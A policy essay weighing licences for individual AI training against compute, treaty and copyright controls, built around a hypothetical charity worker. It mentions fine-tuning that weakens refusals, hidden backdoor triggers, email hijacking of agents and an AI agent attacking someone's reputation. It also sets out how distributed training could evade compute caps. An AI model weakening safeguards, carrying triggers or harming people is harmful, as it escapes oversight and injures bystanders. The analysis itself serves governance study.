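Courts can decide what Ruth may legally do, but whether the state would wrong her by stopping her is a moral question. Her simplest moral claim is that she owns the laptop. In *Right to compute explained*, Barkley and Chinault imagine officials telling a family that its home server is too powerful to run without special approval. They object that the state would be regulating access to computing power when it should regulate harmful conduct.

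Ownership is a good reason to leave people alone while the effects stay on their own machines. It is a much weaker reason when a machine sends emails to strangers, just as owning a car doesn't entitle anyone to drive it through a crowd. In Ruth's case, property rights also count against her, since the charity may own the letters.

Training a model is also a way to learn how models work, and a curious person shouldn't have to prove in advance that an experiment will be useful. Society benefits too, because independent researchers test companies' claims about their own products. To show that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, researchers needed a model they could train. If a company or ministry decided who could run such experiments, it could turn away its critics.

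People who favour restrictions reply that universities already require approval for research on human subjects, and this hasn't stopped the research. Regulators could similarly give vetted outsiders access to dangerous models. This is a good answer for experiments like Kilcher's, which involved thousands of forum users who had not agreed to take part, but not for private fine-tuning, which usually has no human subjects for a board to protect. Vetting would also shut out people who don't yet have credentials, including many of the volunteers who built Masakhane's translation systems.

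The argument about power is that if only a few companies can train or even run capable models, everyone else depends on their prices, rules and politics. Barkley and Chinault fear that limits on computing would force people to rely on centralised cloud services. A licensing authority would be another centre of power, and the interventions against Anthropic suggest how a government might misuse it.

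However, a fraudster can use the same weights as Ruth to escape a company's rules. Home training also disperses less power than its defenders hope, because individuals still depend on companies to publish the models they start from. Many of the loudest participants in this debate have money at stake. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that Nvidia, which sells the chips, organised the July letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it only after people noticed their absence. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. These interests are a reason to rely more on evidence from people with no financial stake, though they don't refute anyone's argument.

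### Imposing risk on other people

Most people accept that Ruth may take risks with her own data. It is harder to say what risks she may impose on tenants and landlords who have not agreed to them. If her agent sends 40 emails a week for 50 weeks and one in a hundred contains a serious mistake, it will make 20 serious mistakes in a year, most of which will harm someone other than Ruth.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, accept some danger from cars because they also benefit from ambulances, deliveries and their own driving. This rule is more workable than one that forbids exposing anyone to a risk without their consent. Taken literally, that would forbid almost everything,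 since anyone who drives to work puts pedestrians in some danger.

The tenants may benefit in the same way. If Ruth previously left half her letters unanswered for a month, an agent that answers them all with a few errors could save more homes than it loses. The agent should be compared with how the charity worked before, when tired caseworkers also made mistakes. The landlords have less reason to accept the arrangement, since they gain little from it and face accusations sooner. MJ Rathbun's operator would do badly on Hansson's test, because Scott Shambaugh got nothing in return for the risk to his reputation.

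Defenders of liberty can reasonably reply that Ruth could pay for the harm she causes. A society that relies on compensation doesn't need to predict who will be dangerous, and it leaves careful people alone. But compensation works only if victims can find the person responsible, that person can pay, and money can make up for the loss. Shambaugh, for example, still doesn't know who attacked him. No hobbyist could compensate the victims of an epidemic, so the case for acting in advance gets stronger as the possible harm grows.

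Prevention also disadvantages the people it restricts. Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), considered the case of a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive because a seizure might kill someone. He concluded that the people the ban protects should compensate that person for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. By the same reasoning, a government that stopped hobbyists from using certain models should at least offer them a supervised way to do similar work.

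Publishing weights raises a further worry because developers then lose control of them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Since they can still publish later but can't undo publication, it is worth waiting whenever a delay is likely to reveal something important about the danger.

But waiting also harms people. If a translation system arrives five years late, the people who needed it go without it for those years, and releasing it later doesn't undo that harm. The danger of a release also depends on what is already available. If ten equally capable models are on Hugging Face, withholding an eleventh protects almost nobody. The argument for delay is strongest when a model has a dangerous capability that no public model has, and few people working alone will ever have such a model.

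### When one mistake is enough

Even if every developer is careful and well-meaning, having many of them can be dangerous. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several people can each take an action that would affect everyone, and each honestly estimates whether it would do more good than harm. Anyone who thinks it would can go ahead, so the most optimistic person effectively decides, and that person is likely to have overestimated the benefits.

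Suppose 500 people could each publish a model that would do great harm, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. With five people, it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. To bring the risk from 500 people down to about 5%, each person's chance of error would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000.

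The obvious solution is to let other people veto a release. But vetoes can also be mistaken. Suppose a different model would do a great deal of good, and each person has a 1% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. These rules then produce very different mistakes:

| Who decides | Harmful model released | Good model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 500 people can release it | 99.3% | almost 0 |
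| Any one of 5 people can release it | 4.9% | almost 0 |
| One authority decides | 1% | 1% |
| A majority of 5 people decides | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| All 5 people must agree | almost 0 | 4.9% |
| All 500 people must agree | almost 0 | 99.3% |

No other rule in the table keeps both mistakes as rare as a majority vote of five reviewers, because three of them would have to be wrong at once. On these assumptions, a few independent reviewers would be better than either a free-for-all or a single regulator. Real regulators are unlikely to make both mistakes equally often. They have a reason to refuse too much, because the public blames them for a disaster they approved but seldom hears about a useful project they blocked.

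The assumption of independence is doubtful. People who fine-tune models read the same guides, run the same safety tests and ask the same AI systems for advice. If the 500 people fell into 20 groups whose members always agreed, the chance of a release would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If all 500 always agreed, it would be 1%. Shared judgement also weakens the majority's advantage. If all five reviewers rely on a test that misses a hidden trigger phrase, like the one in the emergent misalignment experiments, they will all approve the model.

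People also differ in how careful they are, so a few reckless people can cause a release however cautious everyone else is. If 495 of the 500 would never release the model and five always would, the average chance is still 1%, but a release is certain. The curse concerns honest mistakes, and people who want to do harm make the problem worse.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone who could act alone should talk to the others who could do the same, and hesitate if most of them have decided against it. They do not conclude that every such act needs a licence. Connor Leahy roughly followed their suggestion when he discussed his copy of GPT-2 with OpenAI and then withheld it. Two months later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own copy, so his restraint made little difference to whether the public got one.

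The calculation applies only when one act is enough to harm everyone, such as publishing the first model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon. Training an adapter in private doesn't meet that condition. If 500 people each build an agent like Ruth's and 1% of them misjudge it, about five agents will behave badly, each with its own victims. The harm to those victims matters, but the other 495 agents don't add to it. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to control the release of a few exceptional models, but almost no reason to require licenses for fine-tuning at home.

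### What a licence would test

People who want licences for AI often compare it to driving. A driving test checks eyesight and knowledge of the rules, and an examiner watches the candidate control a car in traffic, which is what the licence permits. A licence is generally required only on public roads, so a farmer's child can often drive a truck around the family's fields without one. By this analogy, Ruth could train whatever she liked on her laptop and would need a licence only when her agent started to email landlords.

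Amateur radio is a closer comparison, because it is a technical hobby that can affect people outside the home. In the United States anyone may listen, but transmitting on the amateur bands requires a licence. To pass the entry-level exam, which doesn't assess character, candidates must correctly answer 26 of 35 multiple-choice questions on the rules, safety and basic electronics. People who pass can build their own transmitters and experiment without asking for approval each time, within limits on power and frequency.

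A similar exam for people who run agents could cover how to isolate a machine, how a stranger's email can hijack an agent, and when to disclose that a message comes from a machine. It might have helped a beginner like Ruth, but it probably wouldn't have stopped Yannic Kilcher, who knew the technology well and would surely have passed. Radio licences are also easier to enforce, because other operators can trace an illegal transmitter's signal, whereas a model on a laptop sends out nothing until its owner connects it to something.

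The philosopher Hugh LaFollette proposed a far more intrusive licence in *Licensing Parents* (1980). He argued that society is right to license an activity when it can harm others, doing it safely takes competence, and there is a reasonably reliable way to test for that competence. He thought parenthood meets all three conditions. He wanted to exclude only people likely to abuse or neglect their children, and pointed out that the state already screens people who want to adopt.

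LaFollette's third condition is the hardest one for AI to meet. A driving examiner observes a skill, but a parenting test has to predict how someone will behave for years, and so would a test for identifying people who will misuse a model. Suppose such a test gave the right answer 90% of the time and 61,408 people took it, the number who commented on r/LocalLLaMA. If one in 1,000 would cause serious harm, the test would catch about 55 of the 61 dangerous applicants. It would also turn away about 6,135 harmless people, or 111 for each dangerous person it caught. Real tests would probably be less accurate, because nobody has followed a large group of hobbyists to see which ones caused harm.

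That tradeoff might be acceptable if each of the 55 could kill thousands of people, but it clearly isn't acceptable for preventing fake reviews or rude blog posts. A knowledge exam would permanently exclude fewer people, since anyone who failed could study and try again, but it would catch only those who were dangerous because they were ignorant.

### Duties to the system being taught

LaFollette's licence also differs from the others in that it would protect the child whom the parent raises. Some philosophers think a person who creates or teaches an AI system could owe something to the system itself. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), argue that people who made an AI with a humanlike mind would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they would be responsible for its existence and much of its character, as parents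 partly are for a child's.

The argument depends on whether an AI system can have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, concludes that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have morally significant agency in the near future. It doesn't claim that any current system is conscious, and there is no accepted test for consciousness. What a model writes about its feelings is weak evidence, because it learned from text in which people describe theirs, and because fine-tuning could make Ruth's model claim either to love its work or to hate it.

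If a model did have interests, Ruth might have to avoid training that caused it distress without good reason, and she might need to consider carefully whether to delete its notes. She would also have to ask whether she was right to shape its preferences to suit her job. At present, these concerns give her little reason to change how she treats an eight-billion-parameter model that drafts letters. They would matter more for companies that train much larger systems and run millions of copies.

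## Can access to computing power be licensed?

Nobody can watch a person train a model on a laptop, so many proposals for licensing AI start with the chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. A government could count the chips and require a license to own, rent or use more than a certain number.

### Five ways to control compute

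Of the five main instruments, only the compute threshold is firmly established in law. Developers estimate a training run's compute in advance, and a legal duty applies if the estimate exceeds the threshold. As of late 2026, the European Union has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in force, and California has one of 10²⁶. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required US developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ if they trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At October's H100 rental price, 10²³ FLOP costs about $190,000, so even a small laboratory could have reached the biological threshold.

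A rule on computing clusters applies to the hardware, whatever its owner does with it. While it was in force, Biden's executive order required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

Under know-your-customer rules, cloud companies would have to verify who a customer is, who ultimately owns the customer's business and what the chips are for before renting out many of them, much as banks do before opening an account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could get around this by spreading the work over several providers.

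Biden's order also called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. That instruction ended when the order was revoked, but the government could use other powers to bring the checks back. Ruth would hardly notice them if it did. Her adapter takes two minutes to train, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69 million H100-hours, so a warning at 1% of that threshold would come after 690,000 hours.

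Providers can also guess what a customer is doing from electricity use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Suppose one job in a hundred is a training run, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both training runs and other jobs. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so about five in six flagged jobs would not be training runs. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

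A chip registry would resemble a vehicle register. Owners would report when they bought, sold or scrapped an AI chip, and an official could look up where it should be. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, May 2026) still recommended such a registry as a future measure. American export controls already limit which foreign buyers can get the most advanced chips, but they give officials no technical way to check where a chip goes after the sale.

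The last instrument is a control built into the chip. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner obtains a new licence. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design verifies the chip's location by having it answer a coded signal from a server in a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay shows the farthest the chip can be from the server.

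In an April 2026 survey, Ansari rated on-chip metering as still needing research. The survey cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If work had begun that month, metering would come into general use between late 2031 and 2034. Many chips people already own could never receive such controls.

### The case for starting with chips

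Large training runs are hard to hide. Ansari notes that BLOOM, an open model from 2022, consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, roughly what 120 American homes use. Leading companies now build data centres large enough to see from space. Chips are also easier to control than published algorithms, which nobody can take back, because sellers can refuse to supply them. Developers know how much compute a training run will use before it begins, and a data centre's records can partly confirm the amount.

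Alternatives to a threshold based on computing power are harder to apply in time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, compares several. A threshold based on the number of employees could miss a small company with an influential model, such as China's DeepSeek. Test results exist only after training, and the number of users is known only after release, so a regulator can't use either to decide beforehand whether to impose conditions on the training itself.

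Even so, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute "should not be used alone". It is a poor guide to risk because it leaves out how people distribute and use a model, and regulators may have to update the threshold often. They think it works best as a simple first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look.

A high threshold is also designed to exempt individuals, since no hobbyist will spend $190 million on rented chips. Officials can leave tens of thousands of people on r/LocalLLaMA alone without judging whether any of them is trustworthy. This is an advantage over a personal licence, which would require tests of character and competence.

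### What thresholds miss

A high threshold exempts dangerous small projects along with harmless ones. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an open model builds on the developer's training and adds only a tiny share of the total compute.

A rule that counts only the compute a hobbyist uses to adjust an existing model leaves out nearly all the training that made the model capable. Counting the original training as well would cover everyone who adjusts the model, including someone who only wants it to write more polite letters. Neither rule can distinguish a person who improves the model's Māori from one who trains it to stop refusing requests, because both may use the same amount of compute.

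Distillation makes training compute even harder to count. If a company uses a lot of compute to generate examples with a strong model, and an individual trains a small model on them, it is unclear whose total should include that compute. Bommasani and colleagues list this among the reasons for doubting that training compute can work by itself.

Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years at the low end of that range, or in about 16 months at the high end. The range is too wide for a government to use in setting a timetable, but every estimate in it would make a fixed threshold outdated within a few years. Companies also keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold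 covers more of them over time, even as it misses a growing number of small but capable models.

Thresholds also don't count extra computing done when a model is used. Suppose a small model solves a programming problem 5% of the time, and an automatic test can tell whether a solution works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and the user has done no training. Repeated attempts help much less when no automatic test can check the answer, as with a letter to a landlord.

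*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares training thresholds in the EU, the US and Britain, none of which imposes a duty on computing done when a model is used (the American one had been revoked, and the British one is not statutory). The paper suggests that a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer, though this figure is illustrative rather than measured. Barnett points out that if dangerous results need a great deal of computing at the time of use, they may be feasible only on large clusters that a government could already be watching.

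Agent software is a harder case because it can add abilities with very little compute. MJ Rathbun's operator used existing models, a text file and a program that anyone could download. This involved no training, so even the lowest threshold on training compute would not have applied.

### The 16-chip proposal

Governments could respond by setting the limits much lower. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numerical limits. Two would prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, with licensing or monitoring from 10²⁵, and a third would prohibit it above 10²⁵. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans because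 it thinks such a system could kill everyone.

One draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP but within those limits would need approval. The developer would have to hand over all the code and give supervised access to the data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

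A second rule would stop people from doing large runs in private. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, they perform 16 × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, or about 2 × 10²³ in a year, which is roughly 1/500 of 10²⁶.

| Job or limit | Compute | Time on 16 H100s | Under the draft treaty |
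|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's adapter | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 7 seconds | No permission needed |
| A 1-billion-parameter model from scratch | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 hours | No permission needed |
| Monitoring threshold | 10²² FLOP | 18 days | Approval needed above this |
| Limit for existing models | 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | Further training banned above this |
| Limit for new models | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | All training banned above this |
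| California's threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 years | Banned |

Scher and colleagues estimate that reaching the monitoring threshold takes about a week, assuming the chips run at full rated speed. They think a hobbyist wouldn't cross it by accident, and they seem to be right, since fine-tuning Ruth's Llama would reach the threshold of 10²² FLOP only after about 208 billion tokens. But renting enough computing power for such a run costs only about $19,000, which a small company or a determined amateur could afford. They would then need two governments to approve the project.

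People with ordinary hardware could mostly carry on as before. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the cap is equal to roughly 48 to 160 such PCs. Ruth could keep her laptop, train her adapter and run any model she had already downloaded. Cheaper chips wouldn't soon change this. Rahman estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 37% a year. At that rate, computing that costs $500,000 today would take almost 15 years to fall to $5,000.

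The cap also limits chip memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per weight, so nobody could load that version onto AI chips outside a declared facility, even though the treaty is meant to let people keep using existing models. An office with eleven of the new 128-gigabyte laptops would also exceed the limit if the memory a laptop's AI chip shares with its other parts counted. The authors say their numbers are guesses and leave many details to later annexes, where they could fix these problems.

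The draft also treats chips as one cluster if people network them to work on the same job. If 200 volunteers pooled their gaming PCs to train a translation model, they would exceed the cap and would have to move the machines to a declared facility, so they could no longer use them at home. The treaty's technical body could grant an exception for safe projects, but volunteers would have to ask for it.

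The treaty's limits on research could affect individuals who own very little hardware. Scher and colleagues want to restrict work on more efficient training methods, since otherwise people could build dangerous models with less and less compute. A student who discovers such a method on a laptop and publishes it might break the rules without coming near a compute threshold. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research and want the ban to be narrow. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are skilled enough to advance the most capable models. They would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check what those people are working on, but a talented amateur would be harder to identify in advance.

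### Spreading a run across many sites

A limit on the size of each cluster relies on large training runs needing their chips close together. In ordinary training, the chips exchange huge amounts of data after every step. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and share compressed updates only occasionally, so a developer might divide a banned run among many small sites. The draft treaty would make this illegal, because the networked sites would count as one cluster, but they would be hard to find.

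Rahman, who also works at MIRI, simulated how far a determined developer could get. The developer has a lot of money and wants a model similar to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Each site stays within the 16-chip cap and has an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second. The authorities are looking for illegal training, and the developer has about two years.

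In the simulation, such a developer could exceed every threshold. Hardware for a run above 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1.6 million. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ costs $31 million, and the Llama-sized run costs $441 million. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ costs $3.8 billion and requires thousands of sites. A rich company or a government could pay for some of these runs, but even the cheapest costs far more than an individual could afford. The study is therefore better evidence of whether a cap would restrain large organisations than of what hobbyists could do.

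Passing a threshold is also easier than matching the model the threshold is meant to catch. In the simulation, training across sites wastes computation because the sites' copies of the model diverge, and the limited memory at each site forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the illegal run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model only as good as one from an efficient run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a normal data centre. The claim that distributed training could produce models as capable as today's best therefore looks too strong.

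The evidence is strongest for the smaller runs. Covenant-72B, the largest published model trained with this family of methods, took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about twice that size, and a run of 10²⁶ about 200 times. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extended them to up to 250 times that number. The simulation also assumes that the developer never runs short of good training data. It is reasonable to rely on the finding that the cap can't enforce a ban at 10²⁴ by itself, but to treat the figures for the largest runs as rough guesses.

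The study also compares ways to catch the developer. Rahman recommends neither limiting internet speeds nor monitoring internet traffic. Limiting speeds would hamper private developers but impose an extreme burden on everyone else. Monitoring traffic would achieve very little, since most traffic is encrypted and the developer could disguise the pattern of the rest.

A chip registry with location checks would work better, because a distributed run needs more chips than an ordinary one and somebody has to buy them. Investigators could trace the payments. They could also reward whistleblowers, since an operation with hundreds of sites needs many workers, any of whom might report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and the Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reports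 of illegal chip exports. Inspections at short notice would help as well. The New START arms control treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year, and inspections ran from 2011 until the pandemic halted them in March 2020.

Rahman also recommends the memory limit in the current draft treaty. The limit would raise the cost of an illegal 10²⁵ run by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The run would still be possible, but each extra site would give investigators another chance to find it.

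These measures work best against a large secret organisation with suppliers, employees and bank transfers. One person with a graphics card has none of these, and buys the card the same way a gamer does.

### The price of a lower limit

If better methods let people train dangerous models on less hardware, the authorities would have to lower the cap or accept that it no longer worked. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year if nobody restricts research. The 16-chip cap would then have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three. By MIRI's comparison with home computers, the cap would fall to the level of the most powerful household PCs after about three and a half years and to that of most others a year later. At the 60-fold rate, it would reach both levels in little more than a year.

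Enforcing such a cap would mean monitoring private homes. Officials would have to register gaming PCs, inspect houses or require chips to report how they were being used. Monitoring how people use models would be even more intrusive, since prompts can contain medical questions, legal problems or, in Ruth's case, a tenant's debts. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively and also consider it morally undesirable. They would restrict research partly to avoid such monitoring. Anyone who rejects both monitoring and research restrictions has to accept that a compute cap would last only a few years.

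Barnett, a colleague of theirs, argues that governments should act before they face this choice, because if they later decide that AI is too dangerous to develop further, they may no longer be able to stop it. Chips could have spread too widely to track, more efficient training could have made small clusters dangerous, or someone could have released a model that nobody can withdraw. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few, so once its weights were public, governments would have to monitor even very small clusters to control it.

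Barnett recommends taking steps now that would make restraint possible later, because nobody knows when it will be too late. Governments would track existing chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor chip use and require companies to report their models' capabilities. These steps would not stop anyone from developing AI today.

The argument is persuasive for the largest clusters because there are relatively few of them, their owners already keep detailed records, and a register would cost little compared with the hardware. The register would also be useful to governments that want to know who is training the most powerful models, even if they never want to halt AI.

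The case is weaker for another recommendation, to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent from cloud companies. Barnett describes the costs of the programme as relatively small, but the costs of this part would fall on the people least able to train a dangerous model. Renting gives a cloud company control over access and prices, and may require customers to send confidential data outside their organisation. Hugging Face avoided sending data out when it used an open-weight model on its own machines to investigate the July break-in. Ruth's charity would have the same reason to buy a small machine, but could lose that choice to make it easier for governments to restrain companies with thousands of times as many chips.

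## Can access to training data be licensed?

Training takes text as well as chips, so lawmakers could try to control data instead of chips. People propose this for two reasons. Authors and publishers want a say, and usually payment, when somebody trains a model on their work. Biosecurity researchers want to keep a small amount of dangerous information away from people who would misuse it. These aims need different rules, because paying for dangerous data doesn't make it safer, and a novelist who sells a licence has little reason to check whether the buyer is trustworthy.

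Copyright becomes a problem for Ruth when she trains on other people's writing. If she adds a commercial handbook on housing law to her 600 letters, her program has to copy the text before training on it, and copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission. Whether an exception applies depends on where she lives.

### Europe's opt-out

In the EU, Article 4 of a 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including an individual, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to the works and the owner has not reserved the right to mine them. Mondaq's *Text And Data Mining For AI Training* quotes the legal definition, which covers "any automated analytical technique" for extracting information such as patterns from digital text. If Ruth lived in Dublin and the handbook's publisher had not opted out, she could probably train on a copy she had bought, without needing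 a licence. Article 3 gives universities and other research organisations an exception that owners cannot opt out of, but someone researching alone at home cannot use it.

The EU's Court of Justice has yet to confirm that Article 4's exception covers AI training. In the court's first case on generative AI, Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, is suing Google. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court, gave a non-binding opinion. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, he recommended leaving the questions about training unanswered because nothing showed that Google had trained its Gemini chatbot on the publisher's articles. He added that the exception generally covers training. *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) reports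 that the court follows most such opinions and will rule in the coming months.

Szpunar was stricter about articles that a chatbot looks up while answering a question. He thinks Google may infringe a publisher's rights if Gemini gets round a paywall, or if its answer reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Publishers' special right in the EU does not cover private or non-commercial use by individuals, so this part of the opinion matters mainly to companies. Ordinary copyright could still apply if Ruth's agent pasted whole articles into its letters.

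Many websites opt out through robots.txt, a small file that lists which automated programs should stay away from which pages. The file doesn't block anything, so whoever runs a program decides whether to obey it. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for AI models have promised to obey robots.txt, according to the European Commission (2026). IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, recommends thirteen opt-out techniques to publishers (*AI preferences and opt-out signals*). The Commission plans to publish an agreed list of opt-out methods and update it at least every two years, according to the law firm CMS.

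It is unclear whether a plain sentence in a website's terms is enough to ban automated copying. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, a non-profit group that publishes image datasets, against a photographer. The court found that a stock-photo site's written ban on automated copying was not machine-readable in 2021. Language models can now read such sentences, and the European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) claims that Szpunar's reasoning supports counting them. If they count, a hobbyist would have to read every site's terms or have a model do it.

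Opt-outs also fail when work leaves the website. The law firm Garrigues points out that robots.txt is irrelevant to a small creator whose work circulates by email or file-sharing. A study for the European Commission considered a central registry of opt-outs and, according to Pinsent Masons, found promise in technology that can recognise a renamed or reformatted work. An honest hobbyist could check a dataset against such a registry before training.

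The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy that covers opt-outs. That duty and the duty to summarise training data began on 2 August 2025, according to Open Future (2026), and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But under the Commission's template for the summary, large companies that copy text from the web have to name only the top 10% of sites by the amount they copied. An author whose blog falls outside that group could read the summary and still not know whether a company had used it. Ruth doesn't have to publish a summary because she is not a provider.

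### What American judges have decided

The United States has no opt-out. People may copy a work without permission if the copying is "fair use". Judges decide this by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying (including whether it is "transformative"), the kind of work, how much of it the person copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. According to the judge's summary, which the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) reproduced, Anthropic could also buy printed books and scan them, but it had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026, as Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) reports.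 The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge on the US District Court for the Northern District of California, decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). The case concerned Llama, the family of models Ruth uses. Meta won because the authors who sued had offered no meaningful evidence that Llama's output would flood the market and reduce sales of their books. Chhabria expected authors to win many later cases, and Publishers Weekly quotes his worry that AI-generated books could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed".

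In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether AI training is fair use, and the developer lost. ROSS Intelligence had built a search tool to compete with Westlaw, a legal database. It trained the tool on about 25,000 memos that a contractor had written using Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' summaries of points of law. ROSS could have used the court opinions, which are free, but copying the headnotes was easier. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court's reply that "ease is not a justification for copying". The court noted that ROSS's tool, unlike a chatbot, could not write anything new, so the ruling leaves open whether training a chatbot is fair use.

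The court also counted against ROSS that Westlaw had lost the chance to sell its headnotes as training data. This reasoning can be circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the copying is not fair use. Chhabria rejected a similar argument from the authors who sued Meta. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief in the main pending case against OpenAI that a market for training licences now exists and that judges should count the harm to it. If courts agree, each deal between a publisher and a large AI company will weaken the fair-use defence of people who cannot afford such a deal.

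If Ruth lived in the United States and bought the handbook, she would have a good fair-use argument, because her model drafts letters for one charity and doesn't compete with the publisher. If she sold a housing-law adviser trained on the handbook, her case would look more like ROSS's. Using pirated copies would be the greatest legal risk. For works that their owners registered in time, American law usually allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proof of any loss. Someone who trained on pirated copies of 100 such works could owe at least $75,000.

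### Britain's argument about licences

British law lets people copy works for non-commercial research if they have lawful access to them, and a contract cannot take this right away. A hobbyist who trains a model to study how it learns might qualify. Ruth probably wouldn't, because she wants a tool for her job.

In late 2024 the UK government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, like the EU's. Its consultation received 11,520 responses (Wilkins, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, 2026), and most of the creative industries objected. On 6 March 2026 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) called on the government to reject the exception permanently. The committee wanted commercial developers to get a licence before they train. It also wanted them to disclose their data in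 more detail than the EU requires, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026).

The government dropped its preference for the opt-out that month without choosing a replacement. In its reply to the committee, it said that the law already requires licences and that it would not intervene directly in the market for them. The Society for Computers and Law's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) describes what the government offered instead, including a pilot marketplace called the Creative Content Exchange and a working group for small creative organisations.

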